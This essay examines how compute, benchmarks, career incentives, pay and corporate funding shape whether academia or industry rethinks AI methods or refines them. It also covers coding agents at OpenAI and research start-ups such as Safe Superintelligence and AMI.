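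Access to compute also affects which ideas survive. A new kind of network might be half as efficient as the standard one at the smallest size, but double its relative efficiency with every tenfold increase in compute. It would then match the standard network with ten times the compute and be four times as efficient with a thousand times. A group that can afford only the smallest size would see the new network do worse and would sensibly drop it.

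The refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a similar saving at every size, so a small group can judge a refinement fairly well. Only the large change of architecture had a value that depended on scale. If that holds for other methods, a lack of compute hinders rethinking more than refinement, the reverse of what people usually assume when they explain the division of labour by compute. In the economic model's terms, the expensive equipment would then be needed at the first stage as well as the second.

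Small groups can get round this by training the new network at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's steeper trend this way, using networks of fewer than 30 million weights. In the imaginary example, two sizes would have been enough to raise a suspicion. But a slight error in measuring the trend becomes huge when researchers extend the trend thousands of times beyond the data, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that their totals are sensitive to such errors. They also acknowledge that better settings might have narrowed the gap for recurrent networks, which few people have tried to scale up.

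Small experiments can mislead well-equipped companies too. Later researchers found that OpenAI's 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was derived from small networks. DeepMind's correction took 1.05 × 10²³ operations, far more than any ordinary university group could run.

Small groups could have recognised the Transformer's value. It was already several times more efficient in the smallest comparisons, and Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Four H100s could now repeat them in about seven hours. A good department could have obtained the necessary equipment even in 2017, so academia missed this rethinking for reasons other than compute.

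### What happens when agents run the experiments

In the past year, companies have begun giving much of their routine research work to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes data on the company's own use of agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

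Success rates varied widely by the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise since March may not reflect better agents.

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Emberson's analysis for Epoch, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates an even faster recent trend. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower, but an outside group that wanted the same amount of help would have to pay list prices or find a sponsor.

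Agents could still help small groups more than large ones in some respects. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the protein researcher, blamed academia's defeat by DeepMind partly on the lack of professional engineers in university laboratories, and agents now do some of an engineer's work. Universities can also use the public models examined in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the testing organisation METR, as well as companies can. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models, over a hundred times the number of teams and educators that NAIRR's pilot reached. But access to a chatbot doesn't include processors for training a new network.

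Whether agents widen the gap depends on what limits each group's output. Suppose a student needs a day to prepare each experiment and prepares 20 a month. Four H100s could run about 40 experiments a month at 100 billion billion operations each, so an agent that did all the preparation could at most double the student's output. Suppose also that a company team of 20 people shares a thousand H100s. At the same rate, the team prepares 400 experiments a month, but its H100s could run about 10,000, so agents could increase its output 25-fold. The company gains far more because most of its processors were idle for lack of people to prepare experiments.

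Agents don't help either group much with experiments the size of the largest Mamba run, because the student can't finish even one a month and the company team already prepares more than its machines can run. When the work needs hardly any computing, the student's disadvantage nearly disappears. A quarter of the methods on Barnett's list needed a negligible number of operations, because they were new ways of performing the same calculation or of preparing text. Some of those still took thousands of processors to test, but a student with good agents could now attempt others that used to require a skilled programmer.

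OpenAI's success rates apply to tasks that a researcher had already chosen and described. Such help suits refinement, where the goal is clear and a test shows whether a change worked. But agents can be used for more than refinement. OpenAI has also published results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and a company with thousands of idle processors could set agents to work on approaches that its own staff consider unlikely. It would have enough compute, but its managers would have to decide whether the attempt was worth the money.

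OpenAI's researchers also answered a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep their agents. EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. An academic group with four processors that gave up the same share of its compute would lose about one processor and have three left to test what the agents produced.

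## How careers, funding and benchmarks shape the choice of problem

The economic case for universities assumes that academics choose their own projects. No manager can order a professor to spend a year tuning an existing network, but professors need grants, students need papers to get jobs, and reviewers decide which papers are accepted. In AI, these decisions have come to depend heavily on benchmark scores.

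### How a funder introduced benchmarks

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace benchmarking in AI to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analysed 90,000 papers from leading AI venues published between 1993 and 2018.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, a few American universities did AI research with very little supervision. In 1963 DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million, worth more than $20 million in 2023, and much of it went to Marvin Minsky. Leading researchers helped DARPA plan its programme, and DARPA staff wrote the military justifications on the researchers' behalf. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. Researchers demonstrated their systems on "toy problems", such as a simulated world of blocks, and rival schools couldn't agree on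 what would count as success. In the late 1980s, commercial systems built on hand-written rules failed to do what their makers had promised, and funding collapsed.

DARPA still wanted speech recognition but had little money for it. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed a competition in which each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one, a hidden Markov model, from BBN Technologies. The statistical system beat the rule-based one narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined.

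Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". A crude count of correct words settled the dispute after years of argument had failed to. This fits poorly with the common view, because a funder's contest led the field to replace its method and a company supplied the replacement.

### Why a single score speeds up refinement

Peer reviewers weigh several qualities, including accuracy, simplicity, cost and whether anyone understands why a method works. They often disagree, and the value of a new idea may take years to become clear. A benchmark reduces the judgement to one number, which a program can calculate in minutes. A researcher can make a change, check the score and start on the next change without persuading anybody.

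A large test set also makes small gains visible. If a network mislabels about 20% of 50,000 test images, chance typically shifts the measured error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so an improvement of one point is almost certainly real. With 500 images, chance would typically shift the rate by 1.8 points, and a researcher couldn't tell whether a one-point improvement was real.

Benchmark contests spread from speech to information retrieval and computer vision. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for publication at the major machine-learning venues. Early papers often included a "learning curve", which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced it. In such a table, a method that is one point less accurate ranks lower even if it needs only a tenth of the data,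 an advantage the curve would show.

### How one approach came to dominate

For about twenty years, benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods. Decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines were each popular for a time, and since none was far ahead on accuracy, researchers could choose among them for other reasons. After 2012, the number of papers on deep learning rose steeply, while the number on the other methods stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with farms that grow a single very productive crop and have little else to fall back on.

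They blame careers and resources. If publication requires a record score, the safest course is to slightly improve the model that holds the current record. Bigger networks trained on more data also kept scoring higher, so influence passed to the companies that could afford them. A principal scientist at Apple told the researchers that adding data and computation was the easiest option, because an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable". Koch and others had earlier found that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks in use, so they also help decide what counts as progress.

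The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay for policymakers, describes this as a collective choice problem. Each team racing for a record has reason to work on the leading method, even if the field would benefit if some teams explored others. But the essay concedes that concentration might be efficient, since fewer people would waste time on dead ends.

"Monoculture" is too strong a word for the evidence. Output on older methods stayed flat while the field grew, so their share fell, but people still worked on them. Koch and Peterson also count deep learning as one approach, which hides changes as large as the move from recurrent networks to Transformers. They write that there were essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021, but AlphaFold2 and the first competitive diffusion models date from 2020.

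### Does progress need free exploration?

Since the Second World War, American science policy has been a bargain in which scientists choose their own questions and society expects practical benefits in return. The usual justification is that nobody can predict breakthroughs. Koch and Peterson present AI as a counterexample. When AI researchers could explore freely, they split into rival schools. The field advanced fastest after it let outsiders set its goals, although the resulting networks are hard to explain and use enormous amounts of data and electricity.

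Their argument is strongest for choosing between existing methods. Benchmarks helped statistical models displace hand-written rules in speech recognition, and in 2012 benchmark results convinced computer-vision researchers to adopt deep learning. But a benchmark can only rank methods that already exist. Hidden Markov models were about twenty years old when they prevailed in speech recognition, and neural networks were still in development by 2012 because a few researchers had kept working on them through long periods of poor results. A funder that had always supported the method with the best current results would have had fewer alternatives to test.

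It's also unclear how much of the early failure was due to freedom. Koch and Peterson themselves stress that the computers of the time were too weak to test many of the ideas. A hidden Markov model would probably have done badly in a contest held in 1965, for lack of data and processing power. Computers improved during the same years that benchmarks spread, so we can't separate their effects from a single history. Still, freedom was not enough, since thirty years of generous funding produced little agreement about which ideas were good.

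### What universities and companies reward

Even doctoral students who are completely free to choose their problems have good reason to refine existing methods. Suppose a student has four years for research. A refinement project takes four months and has an even chance of leading to an accepted paper. Developing a new kind of network takes two years and succeeds one time in ten. The student can complete 12 refinements and expect six papers, or make two radical attempts with a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. A radical success would have to be worth about 30 ordinary papers for the two choices to be equal on average, and about four in five students who chose the radical projects would still finish without a success.

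Students usually can't risk failure the way their tenured professors can, and assistant professors who must publish to earn tenure are in much the same position. Researchers also have reason to be cautious when a grant is due for renewal. Staying with familiar work also helps in the short run, since Bao and colleagues found that the more persistent scientists published more conference papers.

Companies strengthen these incentives by recruiting on the basis of the same papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer-science authors. Each additional AI conference paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of working for one of six large technology firms, an increase of about 7% relative to the average.

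Miserocchi and colleagues estimated how publication affects researchers' careers, using submissions to ICLR, a deep-learning conference that makes its reviews and rejected papers public. Because better researchers might both publish more and get better jobs, they compared accepted first-time authors with rejected ones, giving most weight to rejected authors with similar referee scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The increase was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points after three years. Among women in this group, acceptance led to more tenure-track jobs instead. Accepted papers still had slightly higher scores after the weighting, so some of the effect may reflect quality.

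Students need papers that referees will accept, whether they hope to work at a university or a company. This is a reason to doubt that the sectors' different rewards produce different kinds of research, at least among the young researchers who do most of the experiments.

The difference in pay is much clearer. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. The table shows the annual earnings needed to reach the top 1% in each sector, in 2015 dollars.

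| Year | Industry | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 |
| 2021 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 |

AI academics who moved to industry earned 63% more than those who moved between universities, after adjusting for their earlier pay. Among scientists in general, the difference was 23%. Part of the AI premium may compensate researchers for lost freedom, but it is so large that most of it probably reflects demand for their skills.

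Refinement has an advantage because its results are reliable, as March argued. François Chollet, a prominent developer of deep-learning software, told Koch and Peterson that "you can always squeeze some extra juice out of scale". A manager with a product to improve can budget for a bigger training run more easily than for a new idea. High pay doesn't in itself favour refinement, since a company could just as well pay people to replace its methods. Companies can also pay a whole team to work on a project that is unlikely to succeed, without each member needing to get a paper out of it, as DeepMind did with proteins.

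### Who moves, and what happens to their work

If the workplace shapes research, the same person should work differently after changing jobs. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) first examined who leaves universities for companies. Deep-learning specialists and highly cited researchers were more likely to leave, and elite universities lost many people to firms such as Google and Microsoft. Simple comparisons between the sectors are therefore misleading, because company researchers were already unusual before they were hired.

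Jurowetzki and colleagues then matched the movers with similar researchers who had not moved. The movers' citations rose temporarily after the move. This suggests that joining a company brings attention at first, but citations don't show whether the work became more or less original. Jurowetzki and colleagues left changes of topic to future research.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. According to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* on Schneier on Security, the study's model implies that a top-cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times more likely to move the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations.

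The fall in novelty after researchers join companies is the most direct evidence that companies make them less exploratory. But companies hire people just after their most successful work, and people's later work is often less remarkable than their best, wherever they are employed. To rule out this explanation, a study would need to compare them with researchers who had equally successful recent papers but did not join a company.

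Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, so everyone had been willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and receiving 530% more patents, relative to the comparison group. The increase in patents is so large partly because few academics patent anything. The share who patented at all rose by only 6 percentage points, while the share who published fell by 30 percentage points.

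Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined top technology firms with those who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the company researchers' output had fallen relative to the academics' by 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. The company researchers also became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper and less likely to write a highly cited paper on anything else.

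Their published work therefore became more concentrated on AI, as one would expect if companies steer people towards commercially useful subjects. This does not show that they switched from rethinking to refining, because a paper that proposes a completely new network and a paper that slightly improves an old one both count as AI.

### Separating the workplace from the person

All these comparisons rely on the same subtraction:

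effect of moving = (movers after − movers before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose that the share of highly novel papers fell from 10% to 6% among the movers after they changed jobs, and from 8% to 7% in the comparison group. The estimated effect of moving is then a fall of 3 percentage points, the movers' 4-point fall minus the comparison group's 1-point fall. Comparing people with their own past removes the influence of lasting differences between them, such as talent, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a rush into a fashionable topic.

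The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had joined a company. This assumption fails if, for instance, a professor joins a company after growing tired of open-ended problems and would have turned to practical work even if they had stayed at the university.

Researchers may also change their behaviour before they move to a company. Miserocchi and colleagues found that future company researchers increased their output of AI papers faster than the comparison group before they moved. The later fall in their output overstates the effect of the move if they were temporarily publishing more to get hired, but understates it if their productivity was rising and would have kept rising. Akcigit and colleagues found little sign of such a difference before the move, but they looked back only three years.

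Secrecy is harder to adjust for because it begins when a researcher changes jobs. A researcher who then publishes less may be doing different work, or the same work without permission to publish it. The rise in patents suggests that most researchers who move remain active, but a company may patent an idea that a university would have published.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* criticises another explanation, from a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian. Wu and Qian argue that large companies sometimes hire leading researchers mainly to keep them from rivals. Idle researchers would publish less, but it's hard to see why they would also patent more.

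Even a perfect comparison couldn't separate the effects of new managers, faster computers, higher pay and different colleagues. People who work for a university and a company in the same year might provide a better test, since they work under both sets of rules. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, many leading company laboratories let established academics keep university posts at least part-time. Professors disagree about whether such arrangements have since become rarer. Comparing these people's work in their two jobs would still be imperfect, because they can take each idea to whichever employer suits it better.

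### Papers that technology companies pay for

Companies can also influence research by funding academics without hiring them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorts 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their funding acknowledgements. The comparisons below cover 2018 to 2022.

| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Average age of cited work (years) | Share of citations to the ten fields company-funded papers cite most |
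| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 | 77% |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 | 75% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 | 72% |

The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with other funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages are misleading because each group had a different threshold, set by its h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers in the group have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893.

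The link between funding and citations is weak for individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. But the share of variation is normally the square of the correlation, which here is less than 2%.

They also describe company-funded research as insular, meaning that it tends to cite other company-funded research. It did so about 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but the other two groups favoured research from their own group even more. By this measure, company-funded papers were the least insular.

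Company-funded papers cited newer work than unfunded papers, but only by about three months on average. Language processing and computer vision accounted for 58% of the company-funded papers, so the newer citations may partly reflect how fast those fields were moving. The two groups are also less distinct than they appear. Many papers from company laboratories probably count as unfunded, because company employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder.

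These figures can't show whether company money changes what academics do. A company might choose professors who already work on recent, widely used methods and whose papers would have looked the same without the grant. Or professors might adjust their proposals to suit the company. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out, before and after the decision, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers.

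Funders can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. DARPA's speech contests funded researchers who already used statistical methods, and those researchers could then hire staff and train students. A company that supports only professors who refine large networks can expand that work in the same way. But companies funded only about 10% of the papers at these conferences, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. If academic research is too concentrated on refining one approach, public funders are better placed than companies to change that.

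## What researchers in both sectors say about the division of labour

Researchers' own accounts can show why they took up one project and dropped another, because they know what their managers, reviewers and budgets allowed. Statistics on pay, job moves and funding can't show this. But the accounts are poor evidence of how common an experience is. Suppose 100 professors feel shut out by company research and 5% of them write about it, while 1,000 others are content and only 0.5% of them write about it. Each group produces five essays, so half the essays come from professors who feel shut out, though they make up only 9% of all the professors.

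Journalists also tend to pick people who have made a dramatic change, because researchers who were happy to carry on make less of a story. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he started to feel he was hitting a dead end. Researchers' interests also affect what they say, since founders need investors and professors need students.

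### Thirteen ways to live with company research

*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) lists 13 ways for academics to respond to companies that can vastly outspend them. Julian Togelius, of New York University, and Georgios Yannakakis, of the University of Malta, both have tenure and work part-time at modl.ai, a games technology company they co-founded. They know both sectors, and tenure lets them be blunt, but they are far more secure than the students and postdoctoral researchers they are advising.

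They describe two obstacles to competing directly. The first is money. An OpenAI program that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft trained for nine days on 720 graphics processors, which they estimate cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A university group with $50,000 for cloud computing could pay for only a fraction of one such run, and most experiments fail the first time. The second is staffing, because a large project can occupy several doctoral students for years and produce a paper with only one first author.

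The CSET survey of AI researchers supports the point about teams better than the point about money, because its respondents worried more about finding talent than about compute.

| Strategy | Cost or limit, according to Togelius and Yannakakis |
| --- | --- |
| Give up on ambitious work and publish on details | Suits people with permanent jobs, and isn't what they became researchers to do |
| Compete at scale anyway | Too expensive, and academic careers don't reward large teams |
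| Test ideas on toy problems | Less publicity and perhaps less funding; language is hard to scale down |
| Adapt models that companies release | Works badly in fields far from the original training data |
| Analyse released models | May not directly add new capabilities |
| Use reinforcement learning (trial and error) instead of large datasets | Still needs a lot of compute |
| Build small models | Small models can do only so much |
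| Work in a specialised field | Leading AI conferences may reject the papers |
| Choose problems that few people care about yet | Risky and possibly lonely |
| Try things that "shouldn't work" | None named |
| Do work that would embarrass a company | Easiest for people with nothing to lose |
| Found a start-up | Money runs out within about two years, so most start-ups do development |
| Collaborate with a company or join one | The results can't always be published |

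Few of these strategies involve replacing a method. Trying things that shouldn't work is a clear exception. Choosing neglected problems may be another, and a toy problem can be enough to demonstrate a new approach. Most of the others adapt, study or apply existing methods, or avoid competing with companies.

Togelius and Yannakakis argue that academics are best placed to do high-risk exploration. Company researchers have reason to try what will probably work, because failure costs money, whereas in a university the stakes are lower and failure can be instructive. But Togelius and Yannakakis don't mention any drawbacks of this strategy, which can be serious for a student.

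They also admit that universities don't reward such risks. Grant reviewers favour safe work on popular topics, so the authors want universities to stop requiring grants for hiring and promotion. They also think it unreasonable to expect researchers to publish steadily at the top conferences. Universities therefore have yet to create part of the academic advantage the authors describe.

Their own careers are encouraging but unrepresentative. About 15 years earlier, they had helped start a research community around programs that generate game content. The topic was obscure then, but it later became useful for training AI systems to cope with varied situations. Researchers whose topics stayed obscure are less likely to have tenure or to write essays recommending work on obscure topics.

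### Advice from inside Google

In *Scholars & Big Models*, a talk at a workshop for computer-vision researchers, Jon Barron (2023) offered academics different advice. He had worked at Google since finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in 2013. He described progress in a technology as an S-shaped curve. It is slow while the tools are poor, steep once people settle on the right question and a workable answer, and slow again when the technology is mature.

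Barron gave the example of computer graphics, where the important ideas came from academia in the 1980s, but companies such as Pixar and Silicon Graphics were making the biggest difference by the 2000s. This resembles the economic model of Aghion and colleagues, in which whether a project is better done in academia or industry depends on its stage. Barron judged that computer vision was well along in its development, so he expected the next big results to come from industry. He said an unexpected method might let people train the best models with little compute, but he wouldn't bet on it.

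He also gave a good reason to distrust such forecasts. Around 2010, nearly everyone in computer vision thought that 3D reconstruction was solved and that removing noise from images was not worth working on. Noise removal then became the basis of diffusion models. In 3D reconstruction, a new method called NeRF, which Barron works on, far outperformed the mature systems.

A better method may lose to an established one. Barron argued that rasterization, a fast way of drawing 3D scenes, beat ray tracing, which follows the paths of light, because graphics chips and software already suited it. Companies are now building chips and software around the Transformer, and anyone proposing a replacement has to work without much of that support.

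Barron's main practical proposal was for benchmarks that account for cost, for instance by measuring accuracy per watt. He thought this would put academics on an equal footing and help companies, which find most AI systems too expensive to deploy. His employer would benefit. If academics took the advice, many would be making existing methods cheaper, which the common view assigns to companies.

A simple ratio of accuracy to power would also reward very bad systems. A large network that labels 90% of images correctly using 300 watts would score 0.3 points per watt, and a small one that labels 80% correctly using 20 watts would score 4. A program that guesses among ten labels would be right 10% of the time, and would score 100 if it used a tenth of a watt. A fixed limit on model size or compute, which Barron also suggested, avoids this problem. A company could still train thousands of small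 networks and enter the best one, so the competition would be fairer but not equal.

### "It doesn't work at scale"

Some people in industry tell academics that their methods are irrelevant because the benefits disappear in large models. Colin Raffel, who runs an academic laboratory and used to work at Google, responds to such remarks in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (2026). He wrote the post to reassure discouraged colleagues, many of them students.

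The objection has some merit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of a new architecture can depend heavily on scale, so a test on small networks may give the wrong answer. Raffel accepts that methods matter more at some scales than at others. He remembers a Google researcher making much the same objection more than a decade ago.

Raffel replies that most researchers and users work at fairly small scales, where a method that reliably helps is valuable whether or not it helps the largest models. Matching a large model's performance at lower cost is also worthwhile in itself. Working with few resources can also force people to be creative, which sometimes leads to methods that do scale.

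He adds that methods often fail in new settings for reasons unrelated to size. Five years earlier, he and his co-authors had tested published improvements to the Transformer in a different implementation, and most gave no benefit. The exceptions included mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each word, and an activation function called SwiGLU. If small programming details can decide whether a method helps, a method that fails in one company's system may still be useful, and success in one university's system is weak evidence that it will help anyone else.

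These replies defend small-scale research in general, much of which is refinement. They don't show that academics are more likely to replace a method.

Raffel disagrees more deeply with the assumption that research is useful only if a company can use it. His lab has deliberately worked on things that companies don't need, such as ways for scattered communities to build a powerful model together. A former colleague from Google told him that the project suited a university because it was outside what large companies do. More recently, he has become interested in research on the risks of AI, which he says often goes against industry's direction.

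If he is right, some comparisons between the sectors are unfair to universities. For example, a list of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would leave out a completely new way of training models if it were useful only to volunteers.

### What happens when money is short

*Freedom and Purpose* (Bau, 2025) compares the sectors for doctoral students choosing between them. David Bau made products in industry for 20 years before becoming an academic. He thinks the sectors are easy to confuse in prosperous times. A dominant company can let its researchers publish and move freely between subjects, as Bell Labs and Google Brain did, while a fashionable university department can have plenty of money and feel like a start-up.

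In hard times, companies restrict their researchers' freedom to protect their money and hardware, while professors give up money to keep their freedom. Students who joined company laboratories often told Bau that their employer was an exception to this. But he points to the secrecy that has since spread through those laboratories, and to researchers who once chose their own direction and must now work on projects that directly create economic value.

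Bau's account of companies fits the control-rights model, in which a firm can allow freedom but can't make a binding promise of it. His account of professors is more of an ideal, which he partly concedes by adding that academics do this if they are good at their mission. A tenured professor can do without expensive equipment, but a student who needs a job has less freedom to protect. Togelius and Yannakakis compare changing one's research because of competition from companies to changing it to suit a funder.

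Bau believes a company's job is to provide value to its customers, while a university's is to help students and society work out what they want. A university therefore has to protect its credibility, which it loses by exaggerating results or teaching whatever wealthy funders prefer. This view gives universities a special role in choosing goals, but doesn't imply they are better at finding a new method for a goal everyone already shares, such as predicting protein structures.

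### Sutskever's return to research

Barron predicted that company laboratories would resemble the Apollo programme, with thousands of people working on one giant model. Some prominent company researchers have since founded start-ups to work on something else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, so everyone did the same thing and there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

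He thought this period was ending because training data is finite and a hundred times more compute would no longer transform the results. He also argued that today's models generalise much worse than people do, which he considers a fundamental weakness. He therefore expected the field to go back to trying many ideas, this time with big computers.

Sutskever doesn't think new ideas need the largest computers. He said no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people confirmed its value with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer.

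Sutskever said that SSI had more compute for research than its size suggested, because larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and developing product features. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their compute among many projects. That is plausible, but a large company could change how it organises its work.

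Sutskever stood to benefit from the argument because he headed a company selling investors an alternative to scaling. Within days he softened it, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), clarifying that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. OpenAI's later results on open mathematical problems are compatible with that narrower claim, though they make it harder to argue that companies urgently need a replacement for scaling.

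The public cannot judge SSI's own replacement. As of 14 November 2026, FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, had found no model, product, paper or public demonstration in SSI's 29-month history. In July 2026, SSI formed a partnership with Nvidia, whose announcement mentions "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research" and quotes Sutskever describing the research as "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's decision to invest is some evidence that the research is promising, but Nvidia also has an interest in start-ups that need its chips.

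### LeCun's departure from Meta

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years, and his start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. AMI instead works on "world models", which predict how a physical situation will change.

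LeCun's version is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. Another network takes the current list and a proposed action, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and predicts the list for a later frame. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can leave out details such as the exact movement of leaves in the background.

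This design has an obvious way to cheat. If the encoder produced the same list for every frame, each prediction would be perfect and the model would know nothing. Training therefore adds a penalty when the lists aren't varied enough:

total error = prediction error + weight × penalty for lack of variety

The weight sets how much variety matters. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses these two terms to train the whole system directly from video.

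LeCun's departure from Meta is not clear evidence that companies suppress new methods, because he had published the plan behind JEPA in 2022 and Meta researchers worked on it with him for years. Until October 2026, most papers by AMI's staff still had ties to earlier employers such as Meta, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). The journal places LeCun's collaborators on *LeWorldModel* at Meta's research laboratory and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

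H-JEPA, published on 5 October 2026, may have been the first paper on which every author listed AMI as an affiliation. It stacks several JEPAs, with the higher ones predicting further ahead and setting subgoals for the lower ones. Using three levels raised the success rate on a simulated maze task from 18% to 73%. Even this paper has strong university ties. Its lead author, one of LeCun's doctoral students at New York University, became an intern at AMI in May, and another author, Randall Balestriero, is a professor at Brown.

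Balestriero listed only Brown as an affiliation on a paper published the same month. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at four universities, describes a JEPA trained to choose actions as well as predict their results. It succeeded in 93.5% of attempts on average across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel using its usual search method. The model has about 17 million weights, less than a third as many as AlexNet, while AMI's RoboJEPA, also released in October, has up to 8 billion. University researchers are refining the approach at small scale while a company tests whether it keeps improving with size. Neither group has shown that JEPAs can replace language models.

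### Can private money buy academic freedom?

Togelius and Yannakakis warned that start-ups have to show a working product within about two years. SSI has escaped that pressure. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lists funding rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion for a company with roughly 50 employees, or about $160 million per employee. Sutskever told Patel that the main advantage of releasing nothing was that it insulated the company from the "rat race" of the market.

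That kind of freedom belongs mainly to founders. A new employee at AMI presumably joins to work on world models and can't spend five years arguing that LeCun is wrong, as a professor in his university department could. Like the AlphaFold2 team, such start-ups may be good at developing one alternative thoroughly but less good at sustaining several competing ones.

Investors also choose founders who are already famous. Sutskever and LeCun had both helped establish deep learning. David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for a laboratory whose AI is meant to learn without human data, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. Few investors would have offered a billion dollars for neural networks in 2005, but a university can give a permanent post to somebody whose best idea still looks unpromising.

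A research start-up may still work within the accepted approach, as World Labs does. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor behind ImageNet, co-founded the company in 2024, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes its latest world model, which it plans to use in its products, as a Transformer that uses diffusion and improves with more training compute. The company is applying existing methods to 3D scenes and relying on scaling to improve the results.

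It is too early to tell how patient the investors in SSI and AMI are. SSI is less than three years old and AMI launched in January 2026, whereas CIFAR supported Hinton's programme for ten years. Sutskever said that SSI might change its plan if the research took too long. One of his co-founders, Daniel Gross, had already left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta reportedly tried to buy the company.

The two start-ups also differ in how much other researchers can learn from them. AMI Labs promises to work with academics through open publications and open-source software, although Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that world-model companies, including AMI, are vague about their commercial plans, probably to keep rivals from copying them. AMI's papers and code should help others work out what went wrong if its approach fails, whereas another group could unknowingly spend years on an idea that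 had already failed in private at SSI.
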